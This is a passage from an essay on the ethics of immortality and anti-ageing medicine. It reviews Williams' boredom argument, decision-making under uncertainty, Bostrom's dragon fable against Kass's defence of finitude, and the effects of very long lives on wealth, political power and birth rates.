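An immortal whose interests run out can still find new ones, but Williams thought this would only replace her boredom with a future she had no reason to want. A case from Jeff McMahan gives this some support. A twenty-year-old has five years to live, and a treatment would give her about sixty more happy years but change her personality completely. She would hate the sports she loves now, lose touch with her closest friends and take up projects that seem bizarre to her. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. On the other side, they cite Ben Bradley, who argues that as long as she remains the same person, the change in her character should not affect whether the treatment is good for her.

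The treatment changes a person all at once, but an immortal would change slowly. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the threads in a rope, none of which runs the whole length. A thirty-year-old's projects overlap with those she will have at forty, and so on to a thousand, so she has reason to care about all those years. Marya Schechtman answers that a person can lose her identity slowly as well as quickly. Someone who learned that she would gradually turn into a political fanatic would not be comforted that the process would take centuries.

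Schechtman's reply is most convincing when the later self is bad by the earlier self's standards, and much less convincing when the later self is merely different. David Benatar's objection shows why. A small child has none of the categorical desires of the adult she will become, and might find that adult's life dull or incomprehensible. If Williams were right, she would have no reason to grow up. *The (un)desirability of immortality* gives the example of one of its two authors, who as a boy wanted to be a professional footballer and had no idea what a philosopher was. Nobody thinks he would have lost nothing by dying at eight. A defender of Williams could say that the rule applies only to immortal lives, but would then have to explain why.

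Tanyi and Karlander make the best case for Williams on this point. They suggest that a person's future character is close enough to her present one if she could reach it by sound reasoning from what she cares about now. Saul's conversion on the road to Damascus would fail this test, so Saul would have no reason to look forward to life as Paul. But they also distinguish choosing immortality once from choosing at regular intervals to live a while longer. Someone who keeps renewing the choice has to care only about the next stretch, and by the end of it her desires will have changed. Elina chose this way, 300 years at a time, and so do the people Swift's interpreter described, who always want to live a little longer. Tanyi and Karlander reply that some parts of a character may be too rigid to change, which would limit even gradual change, but they admit that it is unclear how rigid these parts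 are.

An immortal might also stay much the same while the world changes. In *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, Mitchell-Yellin argues that this threatens the meaning of an endless life more than repetition or satisfied desires do. He recommends thinking about what people value instead of what they desire, because the world may stop offering the things they value. Swift's Struldbrugs suffer something like this when the language changes around them. A youthful immortal could learn the new language, but the people who spoke the old one would still be gone.

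### Deadlines and achievements

Other philosophers think endless life would be bad for us even if we never got bored. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler argues that we understand a human life as having a beginning, stages and an end, and that danger, loss and limited time shape what we value. A being that nothing could harm would have little reason to value things as we do, so he thinks it is confused to want to live for ever in order to keep what we value. Pollen finds a related idea in Martin Heidegger, who held that awareness of death makes our choices matter. A parent who gives up an ambition for her children gives up less if she can always return to it later.

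Aaron Smuts makes three more specific complaints. Immortals would have no reason to do anything today, so they would put everything off. They could take no pride in their achievements, because with unlimited time diligence alone would be enough. Once they had done everything within their abilities, they would be forever frustrated by what they could not do. The last two complaints are in tension. If some things remain beyond a person however long she tries, then her achievements near the limit of her abilities reflect talent as well as diligence.

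The complaint about delay depends heavily on true immortality. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin point out that a medically immortal person cannot assume there will always be another chance. They are right, but this is a weak deadline, because hardly anyone would start a novel this week over such a small risk of death. If accidents and violence killed one person in 2,000 each year, people who never aged would live 2,000 years on average.

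Other deadlines would matter more. Children grow up whether or not their parents age, and only one person can be the first to make a discovery. People also tend to prefer good things sooner, even when they would lose nothing by waiting, and Pereira and Timmerman see no reason why even true immortals would lose this bias. The deaths of an immortal's mortal friends would also be deadlines, unless she came to mind them no more than the loss of last year's tulips, as Gulliver planned to.

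Scheffler's argument also weakens if death remains possible. Medically immortal people would still face danger and could lose everything, perhaps with more to lose than we have. They would lack the familiar stages of life, but that difference, though real, doesn't seem enough to show that they could value nothing we would recognise.

### Choosing without knowing

Nobody has lived long enough to test any of these predictions. Burley (2009), reviewing the dispute between Williams and Chappell, concluded that neither had firm grounds for their claims. David Beglin and Gorman argue that this ignorance is a reason for caution. Beglin worries that an endless series of projects would make each one less important, and says we don't know whether immortals would find some other way of valuing what they do. Gorman thinks that some people could stay interested for ever, but that a person could find out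 whether she is one of them only by living far longer than people do now.

Gorman sets out the choice in a table and gives a good mortal life an arbitrary value of 100. The last row adds an elixir that a person can stop taking.

| Choice | If she would become permanently bored | If she would stay interested |
|---|---|---|
| Take an elixir that makes death impossible | −∞ | +∞ |
| Refuse it | 100 | 100 |
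| Take an elixir that she can stop taking | The good years, less the bored years before she stops | A very large but finite value |

The usual way to choose is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results, but here that means subtracting infinity from infinity, which has no definite answer. Gorman therefore advises great caution. Pereira and Timmerman reply that refusing immortality is just as risky, because it might mean missing out on infinite good, and that someone who maximises expected value at least seems free to choose it. But it is hard to see how an undefined expected value can permit any choice.

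The difficulty disappears in the last row. If accidents can still kill her, her expected lifespan is finite, and if she can choose to die, the time she spends bored is finite too. She might have two thousand interesting years followed by ten dreary ones before she chose to die. Williams would be right that she had died too late, but few people would turn down the whole life to avoid its last decade. Uncertainty counts strongly against becoming a Struldbrug, even a young one, but in this case it is mostly a reason to try living on.

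### Linden's case and the reply from love

In *The Case Against Death*, Ingemar Patrick Linden defends roughly this option. He attacks what he calls "the Wise View", the teaching of Socrates, Lucretius, Montaigne and others that we should not fear death, and he also disputes the claim that longer life would be boring. He argues that death is bad because it deprives people of the good things they would have had by living on. He wants what he calls contingent immortality, meaning medical immortality for as long as a person wants it. In *Life Extension and the Badness of Death*, Mosakas (2025) examines the same deprivation argument and its limits. In *The ethics case for longevity science* (2026), Han and de Magalhães also conclude that objections from meaning and boredom are not decisive.

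In *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, Moeller, Shorrocks and Lemna (2025) imagine a 25-year-old who can either take a pill to stop ageing or die at about 100. They argue that she could reasonably refuse the pill out of love, and do not try to show that longer life would be boring. Caring for other people is rewarding but tiring, and knowing roughly how much is left helps, as knowing the length of a race helps a runner. A limit can also give love more meaning even if it is arbitrary. For example, someone may think monogamy is only a social convention and still find it meaningful to promise herself to one person.

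This is a fair defence of a personal choice, but it gives no particular reason to choose 100. Moeller and colleagues concede that much of what they say would apply equally to someone who decided in advance to live to 200 or 300. Linden's proposal would also let anyone who is tired at 100 stop there.

They do answer the suggestion that she could try a longer life and die later if she disliked it. They imagine a person of 225 telling a partner of 190 years that they would now rather die than continue their life together, and the partner pleading, "Am I not enough for you?" At present, people who die of old age aren't rejecting anyone. If they could live for as long as they liked, dying would usually be a decision, and the people they left behind might feel rejected. This is a real drawback of being able to choose when to die, and Williams's critics have given it little attention. But she wouldn't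 avoid it by refusing the pill, because a husband who wanted centuries with her could ask the same question when she turned the pill down at 25.

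## Is ageing an evil to be defeated, and what would an undying society be like?

A woman who turns down the pill for herself may still think medicine should end ageing for everyone who wants it. Nick Bostrom thinks it is urgent to try, and he argues for this in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2002) with a story that almost reverses Swift's.

### The dragon and the missile

A dragon demands 10,000 men and women every evening. Nobody can kill it, so the kingdom sends the old, who have at least had some decades of life. The dragon grows, and its demand rises to 80,000 a day and then 100,000. The king builds a railway to carry the victims, and hires registrars to keep track of whose turn it is and comforters to ride with them. Some orators teach that being eaten by the dragon is part of being human.

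Then a scholar who studies the dragon shows that a new composite material can pierce its scales, and a group of scholars and engineers asks the king for money to build a missile. He loses their petition while hunting a tiger that has killed one farmer. At a public hearing a small boy cries that he wants his granny back, which persuades the crowd and the king. Twelve years later the missile kills the dragon, and the king asks why they started so late.

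The dragon stands for ageing, and Bostrom explains many of the details himself. The kingdom spends a seventh of its economy on the dragon, the same share that the United States spent on health care when he wrote. The final tribute is 100,000 people a day, or about 70 a minute, which is his figure for the lives lost while the world waits for a cure.

He argues that the people in the fable have compelling moral reasons to get rid of the dragon, and that our situation with ageing is the same in every morally relevant way, so we have compelling reasons to get rid of ageing. Hardly anyone will deny that the people should get rid of the dragon, so the argument depends on whether ageing is like the dragon.

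Bostrom never mentions the Struldbrugs, and his case excludes them, since he thinks added years of sickness would be pointless. The old people in his dragon fable are as healthy and vigorous as the young, though some wither in the mountain for months or years after the dragon takes them and before it eats them. Swift removed death from old age and Bostrom removed most of the decay, which makes each author's conclusion easier to accept. Readers would want a Struldbrug to be able to die, but they could hardly call it a mercy when the dragon takes a healthy grandmother who has promised to teach a boy to bake gingerbread. Most real deaths in old age fall somewhere between these two cases.

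### Is ageing like a dragon?

In Bostrom's fable, one missile kills the dragon, so the king can't partly succeed. If David Gems is right that ageing is a collection of diseases and malfunctions, treatments would probably arrive piecemeal, and some would work better than others. The fable would include Struldbrugs if the missile stopped the dragon from eating people but left them withering in its mountain while trains brought more. Such a missile might be worse than none. The evidence on healthspan makes such an extreme result unlikely, but a milder version is possible, and the fable doesn't consider it. Bostrom's argument still holds, but only for treatments that keep people well.

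The biologist Richard Faragher, in *Should we treat aging as a disease?* (2015), offers an analogy that is closer to the biology. In a land called Nofruit, everyone has scurvy, so people regard it as natural rather than as a disease. Most scientists never look for a cure, although orange juice would work. If someone found the cure, others would worry about "the medicalization of scurvy". The analogy shows that a harm can be universal and still be worth treating. But people cured of ageing, unlike those cured of scurvy, would not go on to live ordinary human lives. They would have no old age to retire into and no reason to expect death within a century, and critics doubt that this would be an improvement.

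Susan Levin (2024) argues in *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* that nobody can know whether it would be. She follows Kant in holding that we can conceive of our own existence only as finite in time, so we cannot grasp an ageless existence well enough to compare it with our own. She concludes that a government that made agelessness a priority would be acting irrationally.

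But ageless people would still die. Levin grants that accidents could kill them, yet she uses "ageless" and "immortal" interchangeably. The British philosopher John Harris, in *Intimations of Immortality* (2002), cites Steven Austad's estimate that people would live 1,200 years on average if their risk of death stayed at that of eleven-year-olds. Levin's argument would also seem to apply to the king's subjects, who became ageless once the dragon was dead and had no experience of living that way. It would then imply that they shouldn't have fired at the dragon, which would be a strange conclusion.

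### Kass on the blessing of finitude

At the hearing, the king's chief adviser for morality speaks against the missile. Bostrom took the speech's phrases, mostly word for word, from modern writers, and he cites Leon Kass, the physician and bioethicist who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush. The adviser calls finitude a blessing for every individual, "whether he knows it or not". Bostrom took that sentence, dropping one word, from *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, Kass's 2001 essay in the magazine First Things. The adviser's preference for "living well rather than merely staying alive" comes from the lecture *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (Kass, 2003).

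Bostrom then has the adviser declare that human nature is fulfilled only by being eaten. Kass thinks it is good for us that our lives have a limit, but he wrote nothing like the adviser's claim. He says there is no virtue in anyone's death itself, untimely or not.

Bostrom calls the adviser's rhetoric a smoke screen and thinks the boy was right that the dragon is bad because it destroys people. He has a point, since a limit on life can't benefit anyone unless people die when they reach it. But the boy's grief is not a reply to Kass's reasons.

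Besides his arguments about boredom and the need for deadlines, Kass argues that mortality makes people treasure beauty and love one another more deeply. He also thinks that only mortals can be noble, because only they can risk or give their lives for something better. Harris answers each point. He supposes that an immortal couple could love each other as deeply as anyone, and for longer, though he and Kass are both guessing about this. Harris is clearly right about nobility if the immortality is only medical, because people who had stopped ageing could still die for others, and they would be giving up more.

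Kass also thinks immortals would no longer be human, so anyone who chose immortality would be choosing to become someone else. Harris compares this with a woman blind from birth who gains her sight in midlife. She becomes in some sense a different person, but nobody would call her confused for wanting the cure.

Faragher complains that Kass is attacking something nobody can have, because biology could at most deliver a long, finite life. That complaint is fair where Kass argues against true immortality. But Kass doubts that even twenty more years would bring proportionately more pleasure, and he says his arguments also have weight against modest extensions of life.

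Montaigne noticed that he cared less about life as he got sicker, and Kass concludes that decline reconciles us to death. If people stayed vigorous to the end, every death would be a shock, and nobody could comfort a widow by saying that her husband's suffering was over. The dragon's kingdom is a place like this, and nearly everyone there is terrified. Kass may well be right about the psychology, but it is a poor reason to keep the decline, since by this standard the Struldbrugs' decline makes them better prepared for death than anyone.

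### Launching a week early

Bostrom stresses urgency more than any other lesson of his fable. He says that if a cure for ageing takes 25 years instead of 24, more people than live in Canada will die in the extra year. Yet the king in the fable chooses to wait. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist tells him that the missile is ready. Firing it that night would save 700,000 people. But if it missed, the engineers would need about four years to build another, and at 100,000 deaths a day, 146 million people would die in that time. The king thinks for almost an hour, then sends her back to check everything again.

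He was right if the checks made failure sufficiently less likely. Waiting saves lives on average when

(chance of failure now − chance of failure after the checks) × 146 million > 700,000,

which means a reduction of more than about half a percentage point. If the missile had a 5 per cent chance of failing that night, the extra week would have to bring this down to about 4.5 per cent. For a new and complicated rocket that seems quite plausible.

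On launch day a young man begs the king to stop the last train, which is carrying his father and about a thousand others to the dragon. The king refuses because a missing train might disturb the dragon. By the same arithmetic, the king was right if stopping the train would have raised the chance of failure by more than 1 in 146,000.

These decisions matter much less than the late start. The king thinks they could have killed the dragon five or even ten years earlier. At the final rate, the dragon would eat about 183 million people in five years, 260 times as many as it ate during the week of checks. So the fable supports starting research early much more clearly than it supports taking risks at the end.

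The king can also build another missile if one fails. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a gamble that people might not survive to repeat. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might save people from ageing or might kill everyone. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Counting only existing people, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. On many assumptions, the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, much as the king does. For example, someone with 40 years left, who would get 1,200 if all went well, gains in life expectancy at any risk of immediate death below about 97 per cent. But this calculation values a person's thousandth year as much as their next one, and it ignores everyone who would never be born if humanity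 died out. In Bostrom's fuller models, the value of extra years can diminish, and in his post about the paper he warns that it omits other important factors. Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for rushing ahead with AI, and finds that position abhorrent.

### Property and power

After the dragon falls in Bostrom's fable, the king tells his courtiers that they have "some reorganization to do", but Bostrom says little about what this would involve. Swift had already worked out part of it. In Luggnagg, Struldbrugs lose their property and offices at eighty so that they don't end up owning and misgoverning the country.

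The fear about ownership is reasonable. Gulliver expected to become the richest man in the kingdom in two hundred years, and a fortune that grows by 3 per cent a year multiplies about 370-fold in that time. A mortal family could earn the same return, but it would keep dividing the money. If each owner left everything equally to two children, and the fortune passed down six times in that period, each final heir would have only about six times the original amount.

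The 370-fold figure exaggerates how much Gulliver's share of the country's wealth would grow, because other people would be getting richer too. If the whole economy grew by 2 per cent a year, his share would rise about sevenfold.

The philosopher Mark Schroeder takes compounding much further in *Immortality: Promise or Peril?*, a debate published by the University of Southern California. He imagines that nobody ages and that one person in a thousand dies each year. After 20,000 years, about 16 of today's 8.2 billion people would still be alive. A dollar that one of them had invested at 5 per cent when young would have grown to 6 × 10^423 dollars. No economy could grow at that rate for so long, but Schroeder's worry doesn't depend on the figure. The people who happened to avoid accidents would have been saving for longest, and they could dominate everyone else.

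Luggnagg's laws deal with this by treating Struldbrugs as dead once they turn eighty. These laws would be much too harsh for people who stayed young and competent. A country could tax large fortunes, or make everyone pass on most of their estate every eighty years, without also forbidding them to work, buy land or give evidence in court.

The fear that the old would rule permanently is harder to answer. Han and de Magalhães reply that elections and term limits can bring in new people without anyone having to die, and that Germany and the Nordic countries have remained innovative as their populations aged. But the record of those countries is weak evidence about people who might keep their positions for centuries, because powerful people there still retire and die. Term limits don't apply to someone who owns a company, and a dictator can abolish or ignore them. At present, a dictator whom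 nobody can vote out or overthrow will at least die eventually, so the end of ageing could be a disaster for the people living under one.

It might be worse still if the rulers had stopped ageing and their subjects hadn't. The President's Council on Bioethics reprinted Swift's chapter in its anthology *Being Human* and asked readers whether Gulliver could really stay devoted to the problems of the human race while minding the deaths of mortals no more than the withering of flowers. A ruler who had come to see people that way would be dangerous.

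### Who would get the treatment?

Harris expects a divided world of this kind. He thinks the treatments will be expensive, so "parallel populations" of mortals and immortals will live side by side, and he regards this injustice as the main ethical problem with life extension. But he doesn't think it justifies withholding the treatments, just as doctors who can cure only one of two twins with cancer don't let both die. He thinks justice requires a serious effort to share the benefit. Han and de Magalhães add that antibiotics and vaccines were once scarce and expensive too, and that companies will want to sell to everyone because everyone ages. De Magalhães has a declared interest in that market, as chief scientific officer of a biotechnology company and adviser to a longevity fund.

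The comparison with the twins leaves out the power that early users of an anti-ageing treatment might gain over others, since the twin who recovers gains none over the other. Someone who started saving at a 3 per cent return fifty years before an otherwise identical latecomer would stay more than four times as rich for as long as they both lived, even after the treatment had become cheap. This strengthens the case for taxing old fortunes, but it doesn't give the latecomer a reason to wish that nobody had found the treatment.

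Kass finds it odd that people who think a technology is dehumanising also complain that the poor won't get it. He compares them to diners who say the food is contaminated and then ask why their portions are so small. He is right that the two complaints conflict, because anyone who objects to unequal access is assuming that longer life is worth having.

Society may never get to decide in the abstract whether to extend life. Harris expects longer life to arrive as a side effect of preventing heart disease, cancer and dementia. To stop it, doctors would have to tell a fifty-year-old patient that she must die because the only cure might let her live to 300.

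### Crowding and fewer children

If people stopped dying of old age and kept having children as before, the world would fill up. Harris thinks this would happen slowly, because few people would have the treatment at first and birth rates tend to fall as life expectancy rises. If overcrowding became a problem, he suggests a heavy tax on immortality or a limit of one child for those who take the treatment. Bostrom suggests having children later and less often, using resources more efficiently and eventually settling space. Han and de Magalhães argue that if the population has to be limited, preventing births is better than withholding treatment from people who already exist.

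A limit on births could cap the population even if nobody ever died. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and the total would never exceed twice the original population, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2.

But there would be very few children. In a population of constant size, births equal deaths. If people lived 1,200 years on average instead of 80, there would be one birth for every fifteen now, and a town with fifteen classes of six-year-olds would need only one. Rules about wealth and office can't change this, because the shortage of children follows from long lives and limited room. A society could avoid it only if its population kept growing.

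Kass's case is strongest here. He thinks the wish never to age is hostile to children, because children will take our place. Even healthy people, he says, eventually feel they have seen it all, while hope and boldness return with each new generation. He also asks why the old would make way for the young if they never slowed down.

Harris partly agrees. He thinks the need for new people and new ideas is a powerful reason to keep having children, and he considers "generational cleansing", in which a society would decide how long people should live and then make sure they died. But he finds no acceptable way to do it. It would mean killing people who wanted to live, and he thinks engineering embryos to start ageing at 1,000 would be like giving them a slow poison. He also notes that Nelson Mandela was over seventy when he left prison. In *Immortal ethics* (2004) Harris calls immortality a "mixed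 blessing" but doesn't think its consequences are bad enough to justify controls.

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu (2025) reports an unpublished survey that asked 198 members of the British public to choose between possible future worlds.

| Fewer people, longer lives | Chose it | More people, shorter lives | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
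| 2 million living 100 years | 69% | 64 million living 75 years | 31% |
| 2 million living 200 years | 52% | 64 million living 100 years | 48% |
| 2 million living 200 years | 36% | 8 million living 150 years | 64% |

In the first choice, most people preferred the longer lives even though the other world contained 24 times as many total years of life. Savulescu concludes that the preference starts to reverse at about 150 years. With so few respondents, the 52 per cent result is inconclusive, but the other two are fairly clear. Some people may have picked the world of 2 million because it sounded less crowded, and nobody had to give up a child of their own. Still, most respondents seem willing to accept far fewer births so that people can live to 100 instead of 75, but not so that they can live to 200 instead of 150, which is still far short of 1,200.
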